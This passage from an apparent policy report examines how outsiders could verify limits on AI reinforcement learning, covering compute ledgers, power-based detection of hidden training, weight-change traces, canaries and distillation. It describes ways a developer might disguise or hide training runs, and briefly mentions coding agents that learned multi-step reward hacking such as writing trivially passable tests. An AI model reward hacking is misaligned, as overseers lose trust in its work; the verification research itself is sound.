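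The signatures expose few trade secrets, since a hash reveals almost nothing about the file behind it. Trade secrets are at risk when a verifier reads the graders and the training code. Under the scheme with taps, outsiders could infer only the model's number of layers and approximate size. But no outsider reads a specification that stays private, so this protection works only for limits that a program can check. For other limits, the developer would have to let an outsider read the code, perhaps on the developer's premises.

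Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured how much confidential mode slows training on eight Blackwell GPUs, but did not test its security. With 16-bit arithmetic, a training step took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode and 13.95 seconds without it, an increase of 13%. With 8-bit arithmetic, the increase was 24%. Nearly all the extra time was spent on encrypted communication between GPUs.

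Generating rollouts should add less overhead, because running a finished model was only 1% to 3% slower with well-configured software, though it was 30% to 40% slower with poorly configured software. A 13% increase in cost would add $13 million to a $100 million training run, which gives developers a reason to protect only the grader and the code that assigns credit.

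## Accounting for compute to rule out undeclared runs

Protected hardware can sign a record of the work it does, but a developer could still train on other machines, or on the same ones at another time. A verifier can look for undeclared runs by checking whether the declared work accounts for all the computing capacity, because a chip can't spend the same hour on two jobs.

### How the ledger works

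One of the two quantities the verifier compares is the computation that the developer's chips performed. To estimate it, the verifier multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed they reached. The European Union's guidelines for general-purpose AI models include the same formula. *Thomson* (2026), which documents the training of a family of language models, applies it to each stage of training. During reinforcement learning, a separate model scored the answers on its own 32 chips, and the report counts those chips separately.

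The other side of the account lists what the developer says the chips did: pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments, serving customers and sitting idle. The compute that remains after subtracting these from the total is an upper limit on undeclared training, if the verifier knows about all the chips. Nuclear inspectors account for plutonium in much the same way.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three ways to compare actual chip use with declared work. The simplest is to count active chip-hours, for example with electricity meters on each server's power supply, and subtract the hours the declared work should have taken if it ran efficiently. A verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the power the chips drew, or check that each chip's power draw over time matches the job declared for it.

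All three face the problem that the same chip can do very different amounts of useful work in an hour. Baker and colleagues put utilisation at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. If a verifier assumed that a pretraining run reached 40% when it really reached 35%, the declared operations would explain only 87.5% of the hours, and an honest developer would have to account for the remaining eighth. If the verifier assumed 35% when the run really reached 40%, a dishonest developer could use an eighth of the credited hours for undeclared runs. The weather can add a smaller error, since Meta saw the speed of its Llama 3 training vary by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

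Counting operations instead of hours creates a different problem because training programs often repeat calculations to avoid storing the results. Chips therefore perform more operations than the training strictly needs, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a developer could use the difference to hide forbidden work.

The figures below are invented, but they show how modest errors add up over a year.

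| Entry | Share of chip-hours | Error in that entry | Error in the whole ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Experiments | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Customer service | 35% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Idle time and repairs | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Total, if all errors point the same way | 100% | | 7.0% |

Serving customers accounts for half of the total error here. Demand varies, so servers are lightly loaded for part of the day, and the number of tokens they produce doesn't reliably show how many hours they ran. Customers' invoices could confirm how many tokens the developer sold, but no outsider has similar records of the tokens its own staff used.

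### The cost of a reinforcement learning run

Generating one token with a language model takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for each token. Training on a token takes about 6N, of which 2N is for running the model and 4N is for working out how to adjust the weights. A token that the model generates once and trains on once therefore takes 8N, the figure used in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026). Some methods also run a fixed reference copy of the model over each rollout, for which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds another 2N per token.

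Suppose that the bug-fixing agent has 100 billion active parameters and trains on a trillion tokens of rollouts. The cost is

8 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ operations

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% utilisation, sustains 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. It would finish the run in 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours.

A ledger accurate to 1% over a year leaves about 88 hours of the cluster's time unexplained, which is enough for 15 such runs. To rule out even one, the verifier would need an accuracy of about 0.06%. Balancing the ledger every month would not be enough, since 1% of a month is still more than seven hours, long enough for one run. A reporting threshold based on size would also miss such a run. A US executive order in force until January 2025 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, and this one would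 have used less than 1% of that.

The six-hour figure assumes that generation and training reach the same utilisation, but generation is usually much less efficient. A model writes one token at a time and reads its weights from memory for each step, so the chips spend much of their time waiting. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each training step. The paper's own tests, which used shorter answers, gave 49% and 58%.

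In the hypothetical run, the 6N part of the calculation takes about 4.2 hours. If generation takes 70% of the total time, the whole run lasts about 14 hours. If it takes 90%, the run lasts about 42 hours, which is still less than half of the 88 unexplained hours.

The estimate is also too low because it leaves out the compute needed to read prompts and tool outputs, the extra compute each new token takes when the history is long, and the compute used by a grader model. Developers may also discard many rollouts before training, which is why *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts sampled tokens and trained tokens separately. If the developer generated four trillion tokens and trained on one trillion, the total would rise from 8 × 10²³ to 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. None of these corrections alone comes close to the factor of 15 needed to bring a single run up to the margin, though several together might.

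### What real runs have cost

*Thomson* reports that training its large model took a total of 4.6 × 10²³ operations, including reinforcement learning. The hypothetical cluster could perform that many in just over three hours.

DeepSeek's reported compute for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, was also small. The company said that turning its existing base model into R1 took roughly 147,000 chip-hours and cost about $294,000. The hypothetical cluster supplies that many chip-hours in an hour and a half. Training the base model had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours, so the later stages added only about 5%.

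That ratio is a poor guide to current practice, because developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning and leading companies seldom publish how they divide their compute. Redwood Research suggested that the OpenAI run whose grader read the chain of thought might have involved ten trillion tokens. A run of that size would take about 56 hours on the hypothetical cluster for a model with 100 billion active parameters, at equal utilisation. Even that could fit within a 1% margin, although slower generation would probably push it over.

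### Why rollouts resemble customer service

Reinforcement learning is hard to recognise without the developer's description of each job, which limits how far a verifier can tighten the ledger. The chips spend most of the run generating text, and Gholipour and colleagues point out that developers produce these rollouts with the same software that serves customers. A service that generates ten trillion tokens a day would produce the hypothetical run's trillion tokens in under two and a half hours.

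Generating rollouts for training differs in some ways from serving customers. Customers want quick replies, whereas a training step often has to wait for its slowest rollouts. The training program also needs the probability that the model gave each token, and the servers receive new weights after each update.

Weight updates can share chips with text generation or run on separate machines. *RollVerify* (2026) describes an arrangement in which generation and training take turns on the same chips. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which a small group of machines updated the weights, a larger group generated rollouts, and a separate cluster did the grading. With this setup, a verifier watching most of the machines would see only text generation.

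### Recognising training from power and other signals

Researchers can already distinguish with high accuracy between ordinary training and serving a finished model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier classifier that distinguished among AI jobs from ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Later work focuses on whether a chip is training at all.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. They sampled the readings once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, in machines with up to eight GPUs, their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. It did worse when the researchers disguised the training, catching the hardest kinds only 43% to 87%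 of the time. The method also depends on readings that the operator cannot falsify, which would require new security features on the chips.

The classifier flagged about 3% of non-training work as training. At that rate, it would flag around 3,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 chips that were all serving customers. A verifier could use those flags to decide where to look, but the error is three times the ledger's 1% margin.

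An external sensor removes the need to trust the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training, text generation and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power while the chip updated the weights.

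In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied a much cheaper option, a power meter for the entire building. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The most effective disguise they tried hid 13% of runs for a full day, but required 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

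These results come from simulated power data, and the detector picks up a regular cycle rather than training itself. Kimpson and colleagues note that some legitimate work, such as evaluating a model on a large batch of questions, may produce a similar cycle. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) still supports the broad contrast, describing training as running near full power with sudden drops and customer demand as varying at random.

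None of the three detection studies lists reinforcement learning among its training workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would probably detect a chip that updates the weights, but chips that only generate rollouts would look like any others generating text. Detecting reinforcement learning with the building meter is harder. In the simulations, the target training run drew 90% of the power used for AI work, while smaller training jobs ran in the background whether or not the developer was cheating. The few machines that update the weights in a run like *Mellum2*'s could easily go unnoticed among those smaller jobs.

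Network traffic may reveal more. Rollout servers receive new copies of the model's weights during training, and at two bytes per parameter, each copy of the hypothetical model's weights is 200 GB. Servers for customers can keep the same weights for weeks, so a verifier who saw 200 GB arriving at a group of servers every few minutes would have good reason to ask why. The absence of such transfers would prove much less, because their size and frequency depend on the training method.

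Scher and Thiergart propose limiting network bandwidth to prevent training instead of detecting it. Chips in a group of, say, 128 could communicate quickly with one another, but the group's connection to the outside would be fast enough only for text. The group could not take part in a much larger training run, whatever its operator claimed about utilisation. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 chips would need about six months for the hypothetical run. They would need less than two days to train a model a tenth of the size on a tenth of the tokens. The bandwidth limit would also hinder permitted work on images and video.

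### Whether compute can reveal the reward or the horizon

Even with a perfect ledger of compute, verifiers could determine little about which rewards and horizons were used in training. Gholipour and colleagues note that the choice of reward affects how much compute the training signal takes but not the basic loop of generating, scoring and updating. Changing the discount factor, and with it the training horizon, affects the arithmetic on only a few numbers per action, which is negligible compared with the trillions of operations needed to process the text.

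The compute used for grading gives a verifier a little more evidence about the reward type. A test suite runs on ordinary processors and would barely show up in a ledger of AI chips, but an overseer model that judged every action would show up clearly. If it had as many active parameters as the agent and read each token once, it would add about 2 × 10²³ operations to the hypothetical run, a quarter of the original compute. If a developer declared this kind of oversight but could not show where it took place, the verifier would have reason to question the declaration. Heavy compute use by a grader model would not show that every action was judged, because the model may be judging final results. The ledger would also have to include any separate cluster used for grading, as in *Mellum2*.

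Episode length may leave a clearer trace. If each action and the response to it add 1,000 tokens to the agent's history, an episode of 50 actions ends with 50,000 tokens and one of 200 actions ends with 200,000. If the server keeps intermediate results for the whole history in memory, memory use grows as the episode continues. Otherwise, the server has to process the history again before each action, averaging about 25,000 tokens per action in the shorter episode and 100,000 in the longer one. Long episodes also spend more time waiting for tools, and the longest ones delay the rest of the batch.

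A verifier who knew the model and hardware might use these traces to check a declared limit of 50 actions. No published test has shown how precise this check would be, and a few long episodes among many short ones would be hard to see. *RollVerify* interrupts long rollouts and continues them after the next weight update, so a short generation phase doesn't imply short episodes. A long episode would also leave the same trace whether the developer rewarded it step by step or only at the end.

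### Narrowing the margin

Better measurement inside known data centres would leave less compute unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues think that small error bars might require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chips could sign measurements of their own activity. They also hope to distinguish pretraining from later stages, but do not claim to have demonstrated this.

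An inspector could classify jobs more accurately by reading a job's code once while recording the power the job draws, then comparing later power readings with that recording. Scher and Thiergart suggest this for chips that serve finished models. It would be poor at separating rollouts from customer service if the same model and software produced both.

Cloud companies already keep billing records of who rented which chips and for how long. Heim and colleagues propose that they could also ask customers to declare what they are running. A developer would find these records harder to alter than its own, because another company holds them. But each provider sees only its own machines, so a regulator would have to combine records from several providers to catch a developer that split its work among them. Developers that own their data centres have no outside provider to keep such records, and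 some cloud companies train advanced models themselves.

Every ledger depends on the verifier knowing how many chips there are, which a chip registry would record. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips on site and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Alternatively, verifiers could check a chip's approximate location by measuring how quickly it responds to servers in known places. This would be less intrusive, but someone who extracted the chip's private key could make it appear to be elsewhere. Inspections need no new technology, but they require access that companies and governments may refuse.

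Registries may also miss chips sold before registration began. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. No ledger can detect a run small enough to be done on these missing chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 unregistered chips could complete the hypothetical run in 23 days, or about two months if generation took 70% of the time.

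Finding a hidden site of that size would be difficult. Baker and colleagues list satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, financial audits and inspections of suspicious buildings, but treat these as supplements because a determined developer could get around them. A site with 1,000 chips could also train a model jointly with other sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

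## Traces of reinforcement learning in weights and behaviour

A training run on unregistered chips does not appear in a compute ledger, but the developer gains little from it unless someone uses the resulting model. A verifier who can examine that model may find evidence of what the developer left out of its declaration. The verifier might be able to infer the kind of training from the weights and the training tasks from the model's answers.

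### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after a stage of training. They calculated the share of weights that stayed the same:

unchanged share = 1 − (weights that differ ÷ all weights)

Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were in almost every layer. After more than 8,000 updates, 86.0% of the weights in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero still matched those of the starting model.

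Later papers confirm the contrast, though less sharply. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged. The cleanest comparison is between two models that started from the same 14-billion-parameter base and reached similar mathematics scores. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning kept 18.8% of its weights unchanged, and the one trained with reinforcement learning kept 68.3%.

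The ranges for supervised and reinforcement learning models overlap in *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). One supervised model kept 60.4% of its weights, while one reinforcement learning model kept only 46.5%. A verifier using a 50% cutoff would have misclassified one of the six supervised models and one of the seven trained by reinforcement learning.

The result also depends on how the verifier counts. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Under that rule, a weight of 0.0001 could change by 9% and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a relative tolerance instead, which counts any change in the stored number. Two of the models they measured also appear in *Sparsity Curse*, which used the fixed tolerance:

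| Model | Unchanged, fixed tolerance | Unchanged, relative tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | 70.3% | 45.5% |

A gap of about 24 percentage points for the same pair of checkpoints is larger than many differences between training methods, so any standard based on unchanged weights would have to specify how to count them.

A test based on the share of unchanged weights would also have to allow for the size of the model and the length of the run. Within one model family, preference training left 81.4% of weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter model. In a run that Mukherjee and colleagues tracked across checkpoints, the unchanged share fell as training continued, then levelled off at around 80%. The lowest figures that Zhu and colleagues report for reinforcement learning, 38.4% and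 36.3%, come from a small model that NVIDIA trained for an unusually long time on a broad mixture of tasks. Since developers have scaled up reinforcement learning, the trace may be fainter in current models than in those researchers have measured.

### Familiar text leaves a similar trace

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested what causes the difference. Some of their comparisons used preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers that the developer collected beforehand. Others used rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own correct answers.

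| Training method | Text used | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Unfamiliar | 6.8% |
| Preference training, two models | Unfamiliar | 6.8% and 7.7% |
| Preference training after fine-tuning on similar data | Familiar | 81.4% |
| Rejection sampling, one round | The model's own answers | 91.2% |
| Rejection sampling, repeated rounds | The model's own answers | 69.4% |

In the table, the unchanged share depends on how familiar the text was to the model, regardless of what the method is called. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a primary cause of a high unchanged share is in-distribution data, meaning text close to what the model already tends to write. Such text can come from the model itself, or from a fixed dataset if the developer has first fine-tuned the model on the same or similar data, as in the preference training that left 81.4% unchanged. A model already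 gives in-distribution text a high probability, so learning from it should require less change. Other features of reinforcement learning mattered much less. For example, many algorithms include a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version, but removing this penalty lowered the unchanged share only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

The rejection sampling results are weaker evidence than they look. Mukherjee and colleagues class the method as supervised fine-tuning, but discarding wrong answers has the same effect on the gradient as giving them a reward of 0. Both rows therefore combine familiar text with an outcome reward. The preference training rows are more informative because the feedback is the same kind in both cases but the traces are very different. The table doesn't include a model fine-tuned on its own unselected answers. If training that model also left most of its weights unchanged,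 the case against reward as the cause would be much stronger.

This could give a verifier both false positives and false negatives. A developer might appear to have used reinforcement learning if it fine-tuned on a textbook rewritten by its own model, and might appear not to have if it trained on other people's preferences.

### Whether the weights show the type of reward

A rule against outcome rewards on long episodes permits many other uses of reinforcement learning, so detecting reinforcement learning would not show that the rule had been broken. The verifier would need a trace that differs between reward types.

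The published figures give little reason to expect that process and outcome rewards leave different shares of a model's weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues include a model trained with PRIME, an algorithm that uses a process reward model, and 77.0% of its weights were unchanged after training. The figure was 80.8% for a model from the *Math-Shepherd* project, which experimented with rewards for each step. Both figures fall between those for two models trained with GRPO, 68.5% and 86.0%. However, the name GRPO doesn't identify the type of reward, since *DeepSeekMath* describes both an outcome version and a process version of the algorithm.

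*Sparsity Curse* allows a better comparison because it used the same fixed tolerance and its reinforcement learning models all received verifiable rewards, which a program calculates by checking an answer or running tests. Training left between 46.5% and 85.7% of these models' weights unchanged, and the PRIME model's 77.0% is well within that range.

Even PRIME ("process reinforcement through implicit rewards") is an imperfect example of process rewards, because a rule that classified rewards by the origin of their labels would probably treat implicit rewards as outcome-based.

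Mukherjee and colleagues came closest to a controlled test when they compared two models that started from the same checkpoint. They trained one on preferences, which they describe as an implicit outcome reward, and the other was the PRIME model. Preference training left 87.1% of the weights unchanged and PRIME left 77.0%, but the training data also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward.

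The two methods also changed many of the same weights. PRIME changed 59.1% of the weights that preference training had changed, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. Since such different training changed so many of the same weights, the location of the changes is probably better evidence about the starting model than about the reward.

Zhu and colleagues looked for another kind of trace by breaking each weight matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies signals along them. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the strongest directions noticeably, while reinforcement learning left them almost in place. The same was true of models trained on preferences and of agents trained on web research, online shopping and software repair, which take many actions in an episode. Because the pattern appears so widely, it is a better general sign of reinforcement learning but less useful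 for checking a horizon. Models that wrote a single mathematical answer showed the same pattern as agents that worked through many steps.

### Rounding or geometry

Researchers disagree about why so many weights stay the same. One explanation is that rounding erases very small changes to a weight, because most training programs run the model in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

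Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a change must be at least roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to show up after rounding. With the usual optimiser, a typical update changes a weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in their experiments. A weight of 0.01 would have to change by about 0.00004, or 13 times as much. In the five models they examined, about 95% to 98% of the weights were too large for a typical update to show.

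Their measurements fit this calculation. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each update, so the training program computed a change for nearly all of them. After rounding, about 99% had the same value as before, but this figure is for one update and can't be compared with the 68.5% to 96.0% for whole runs. Training programs usually keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes accumulate. Thirteen updates in the same direction would alter the rounded weight of 0.01, while updates in opposite directions would cancel out.

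Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding exaggerates how stable the weights appear. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent stability vanished. They also cite work showing that it mostly disappears when weights are stored in a 32-bit format. But they argue that rounding cannot be the whole explanation, because with the precise copy, any steady pressure on a weight would eventually show up. In their view, each update can change the model's behaviour only slightly, the pretrained model's structure steers the change away from its strongest directions, and rounding then hides the smallest changes.

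They compared which weights changed in five training runs that used different data and algorithms but started from the same model. In a middle layer, about 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with around 43% expected by chance. In another experiment, they rearranged the weights in two layers without changing what the model computed. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others.

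The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because Miahi and Belilovsky mainly explain how many weights change in a single update, while Zhu and colleagues explain which ones change over a whole run. Both cast doubt on the idea that familiar text is the main cause. The optimiser divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a small gradient does not necessarily produce a small update. If the preference training runs on familiar and unfamiliar text also used different learning rates, that difference may account for part of the gap between 81.4% and 6.8%.

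### How easily the trace could mislead

How hard the trace would be to fake depends on what causes it. If rounding and the learning rate determine the share of weights left unchanged, that share reflects routine engineering settings, which a developer can choose for legitimate reasons and which have no necessary connection with the reward. A misleading figure would then be about as easy to produce as an honest one. Developers do not have complete freedom, however, since Miahi and Belilovsky found that reinforcement learning became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005.

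The geometric pattern would probably be harder to fake, because it comes from the pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues tried a method that steers training towards the strongest directions, but it gave no clear benefit, and training often collapsed at higher learning rates. A developer that wanted its reinforcement learning to resemble supervised fine-tuning might have to accept a worse model. This is only an inference, because the experiments aimed to improve training and did not test concealment.

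All of these tests also need the checkpoint from immediately before the training in question. Researchers could run them because the developers had published the checkpoints from both before and after that training. If a verifier has only the original pretrained model and the final product, the comparison covers every stage in between, and one stage of supervised fine-tuning may change most of the weights. A similar model can't replace the missing checkpoint, because its weights don't correspond one to one with those of the model under test.

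The developer could supply the earlier checkpoint and prove that it had committed to it at the time. The verifier could then check whether the share of unchanged weights fits what the developer said about that stage. If the developer declared ordinary supervised fine-tuning on textbook solutions and 90% of the weights were unchanged, the verifier would have good reason to ask for the training data. This only works for declared stages, because a developer that hid a run would be unlikely to supply the checkpoint from before it.

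The rounding effect may be more useful for storing evidence than for detecting a breach. Miahi and Belilovsky used it to update the weights on rollout servers by sending only the values that had changed. This reduced each transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to about 140 MB, and the servers could reconstruct the rounded weights exactly. If a 100-billion-parameter model compressed equally well, 20,000 checkpoints would take up about 40 terabytes instead of 4,000, so a developer could feasibly keep the rounded weights from every update. The verifier would still need the unrounded weights and the optimiser state from the start of a segment to rerun it exactly.

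The same technique weakens one clue from network traffic, the size of the weight updates sent to rollout servers. A verifier who expected 200 GB per update might see only 2 GB.

### Testing for practised prompts

A verifier without any checkpoints can still query the model. The usual test for whether a developer trained a model on a particular text is whether the model predicts that text unusually well. This test suits supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of the training text. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies the prompt but the model writes the answers, so there may be no fixed text for it to memorize.

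Researchers have therefore designed tests around other changes. Min-kNN samples several answers to a prompt and measures how closely the most similar ones match, because answers to prompts used in reinforcement learning tend to become more alike. Self-Critique looks for changes in the model's uncertainty about its next token.

In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested both, along with ten more general methods, on models trained at a realistic scale. They put an open model with 7 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million examples, preference training on 260,000 pairs and reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. Before each stage, they set aside 250 examples from each of four areas: mathematics, coding, following instructions and general questions. The methods then had to distinguish these from 250 examples in the same area that the model had trained on.

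Each method's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unused one. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The best method averaged 0.529 across all stages and areas. Min-kNN averaged 0.509 and Self-Critique 0.504.

The results were even closer to guessing for the model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Averaged over the four areas, no method scored above about 0.51 on that model, and the method that did best overall scored 0.49. The highest score in any single area was Min-kNN's 0.571 in mathematics.

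Earlier tests may have looked better because researchers ran them on small training sets. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on sets of different sizes, one standard method scored 0.80 with 10,000 examples but 0.50 with 100,000. Comparing the model's predictions with those of a separate reference model raised the score on the larger set to about 0.73, but this advantage also faded as the training set grew. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which makes models memorise individual texts most strongly.

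High scores can also come from a badly designed test. When Zhang and colleagues used a method to distinguish coding examples from general questions, it scored 0.908 even though the model had trained on neither set, because the method was detecting the difference in subject. A regulator could make the same mistake by comparing a developer's suspected training tasks with tasks from another source. To avoid this, it would need to compare them with similar tasks that the developer had certainly never used.

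*WildTrace* leaves open the possibility that detection could work in some cases. Training hundreds of times on a few environments would give a model many more chances to develop recognisable habits than one pass through 170,000 prompts. An earlier checkpoint would also give an auditor more evidence, as in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*. But without either advantage, an outsider with a list of suspicious bug reports currently has little chance of showing that the developer used them. Even success would only identify the prompts, not whether the developer rewarded each action or the final result.

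### Planting a signal in the training data

Instead of looking for whatever traces training happens to leave, an auditor can plant something recognisable in data that the developer may later use. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, developed this approach for companies that promise not to train on documents their customers upload. The auditor acts as an ordinary customer:

1. The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker and asks questions about them.
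2. The questions include an instruction that leads the model to add an unusual flourish to its answer, such as a string of capital letters resembling a signature.
3. The auditor gives favourable feedback to marked answers that contain the flourish.
4. After the developer releases a new model, the auditor measures whether the marker makes the flourish more likely in documents the model has never seen.

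If the developer trained on the documents together with the feedback, the new model should slightly favour the flourish when the marker appears. If the developer removed the documents first, the model could not have learned that connection.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 small models for each of two datasets. They trained half of each group with the documents and half without, and the planted examples made up 1% of the training data. They set the threshold so that at most 10% of the compliant models would trigger a false alarm. The test detected 67% of the violating models on one dataset and 60% on the other. These estimates are imprecise, and the interval for the first is 33% to 77%.

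The signal was faint because only 17% to 23% of the reward models' strong preference for the flourish carried through training into the final models. On the first dataset, the marker made the flourish only about 8% more probable, so the auditor had to average over many questions. A more traditional test, which planted random text and checked whether the model had memorised it, had an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.756 for the behavioural test.

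An outside auditor might struggle to match these conditions. To make up 1% of a training set of 144,000 interactions, the auditor would need 1,440 planted conversations to survive the developer's filtering. The signal collapsed when the share fell below 0.1%. The auditor also needs the probabilities that the model gives to individual tokens, which some companies do not provide. The experiments used models with about 1.5 to 2 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

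### What a positive result proves

Chen and colleagues report that 87% of the models their test flagged on the first dataset had broken the rule. That figure depends on the share of all tested models that had broken the rule, which was half in the experiment. A regulator would probably expect a smaller share.

Suppose that 10 of 100 developers train on forbidden documents. A test that detects 67% of them flags about 7. It also flags 9 of the 90 compliant developers, if the false alarm rate is 10%. Of the 16 or so developers flagged, about 43% are in breach:

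0.1 × 0.67 / (0.1 × 0.67 + 0.9 × 0.10) ≈ 0.43

The same calculation with other starting assumptions gives:

| Share of developers in breach | Chance of a breach after a positive result | Chance of a breach after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 4% |
| 1% | 6% | 0.4% |

The uncertainty in the detection rate matters less than the share of developers assumed to be in breach. If that share is 10%, replacing the 67% detection rate with the lower or upper end of its interval changes the 43% to 27% or 46%. In each case, a positive result would justify inspecting the developer's records but not imposing a penalty.

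Lowering the false alarm rate would help most. Chen and colleagues report that the detection rate stayed about the same when they reduced false alarms from 10% to 1%. At 1%, a positive result would mean an 88% chance of a breach, even if only one developer in ten broke the rule. But they had only 50 compliant models for each dataset, so a 1% rate corresponds to half a model. If none of the 50 triggered an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The auditor would need to test hundreds of compliant models to confirm a 1% rate.

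Repeating the test on the same model might not help much either. Chen and colleagues found a strong signal in some violating models, while others were indistinguishable from compliant ones. If the signal disappeared during training, asking the model more questions would not recover it.

### Inferring rewards from a model's habits

A model's behaviour can also suggest what its developer rewarded. If a coding agent writes tests that are trivial to pass, as in the *MONA* experiment, a verifier might suspect that its developer rewarded it for passing them several steps later.

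But the same habit can have other causes. Farquhar and colleagues also saw multi-step reward hacking under step-level rewards, and a model learned to misbehave because of a bug in Anthropic's token weights. A model can also learn habits from another model's outputs. A tendency to seek rewards would therefore be a reason to examine the training, but it would not show which reward or horizon produced it.

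The lack of such a habit would prove even less, because the grader may have been hard to exploit, or the verifier's tasks may not have given the agent an opportunity to show the habit. A developer could break the rule by training an agent on 200-action episodes and, with a well-designed test suite, still end up with a model that does honest work.

None of the weight comparisons, prompt tests or canaries measures the training horizon. A canary for this might reward an agent for an arbitrary early choice, such as which of two equivalent files it opens first, but deliver the reward 100 actions later. If the finished model had learned to prefer the rewarded file, training must have linked the delayed reward to the early choice. Chen and colleagues' method suggests that such a preference could survive training, but their canaries paired each answer with immediate feedback.

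The verifier would also have to get the task into the training run. A cooperative developer could include it among its environments, but could also provide the logs, and recomputing the credit from those would answer the question more directly. If the developer was hiding the run, the verifier could not add the task.

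## When the rewarded training happened in another model

A developer might never reward its coding agent for passing tests after 200 actions, but train it on transcripts from another model that was rewarded that way. Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation. The student's training record would then list only supervised fine-tuning, and could still be accurate.

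### DeepSeek's distilled models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how much a student model can gain from another model's rewarded training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a very large model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A checkpoint of that model then wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. It added roughly 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, for a total of 804,745. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on this dataset, without reinforcement learning.

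For comparison, it also trained a Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 updates. Both models in this table have 32 billion parameters and were trained from the same base model.

| Test | Distilled | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1% | 55.0% |
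| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2% | 40.2% |

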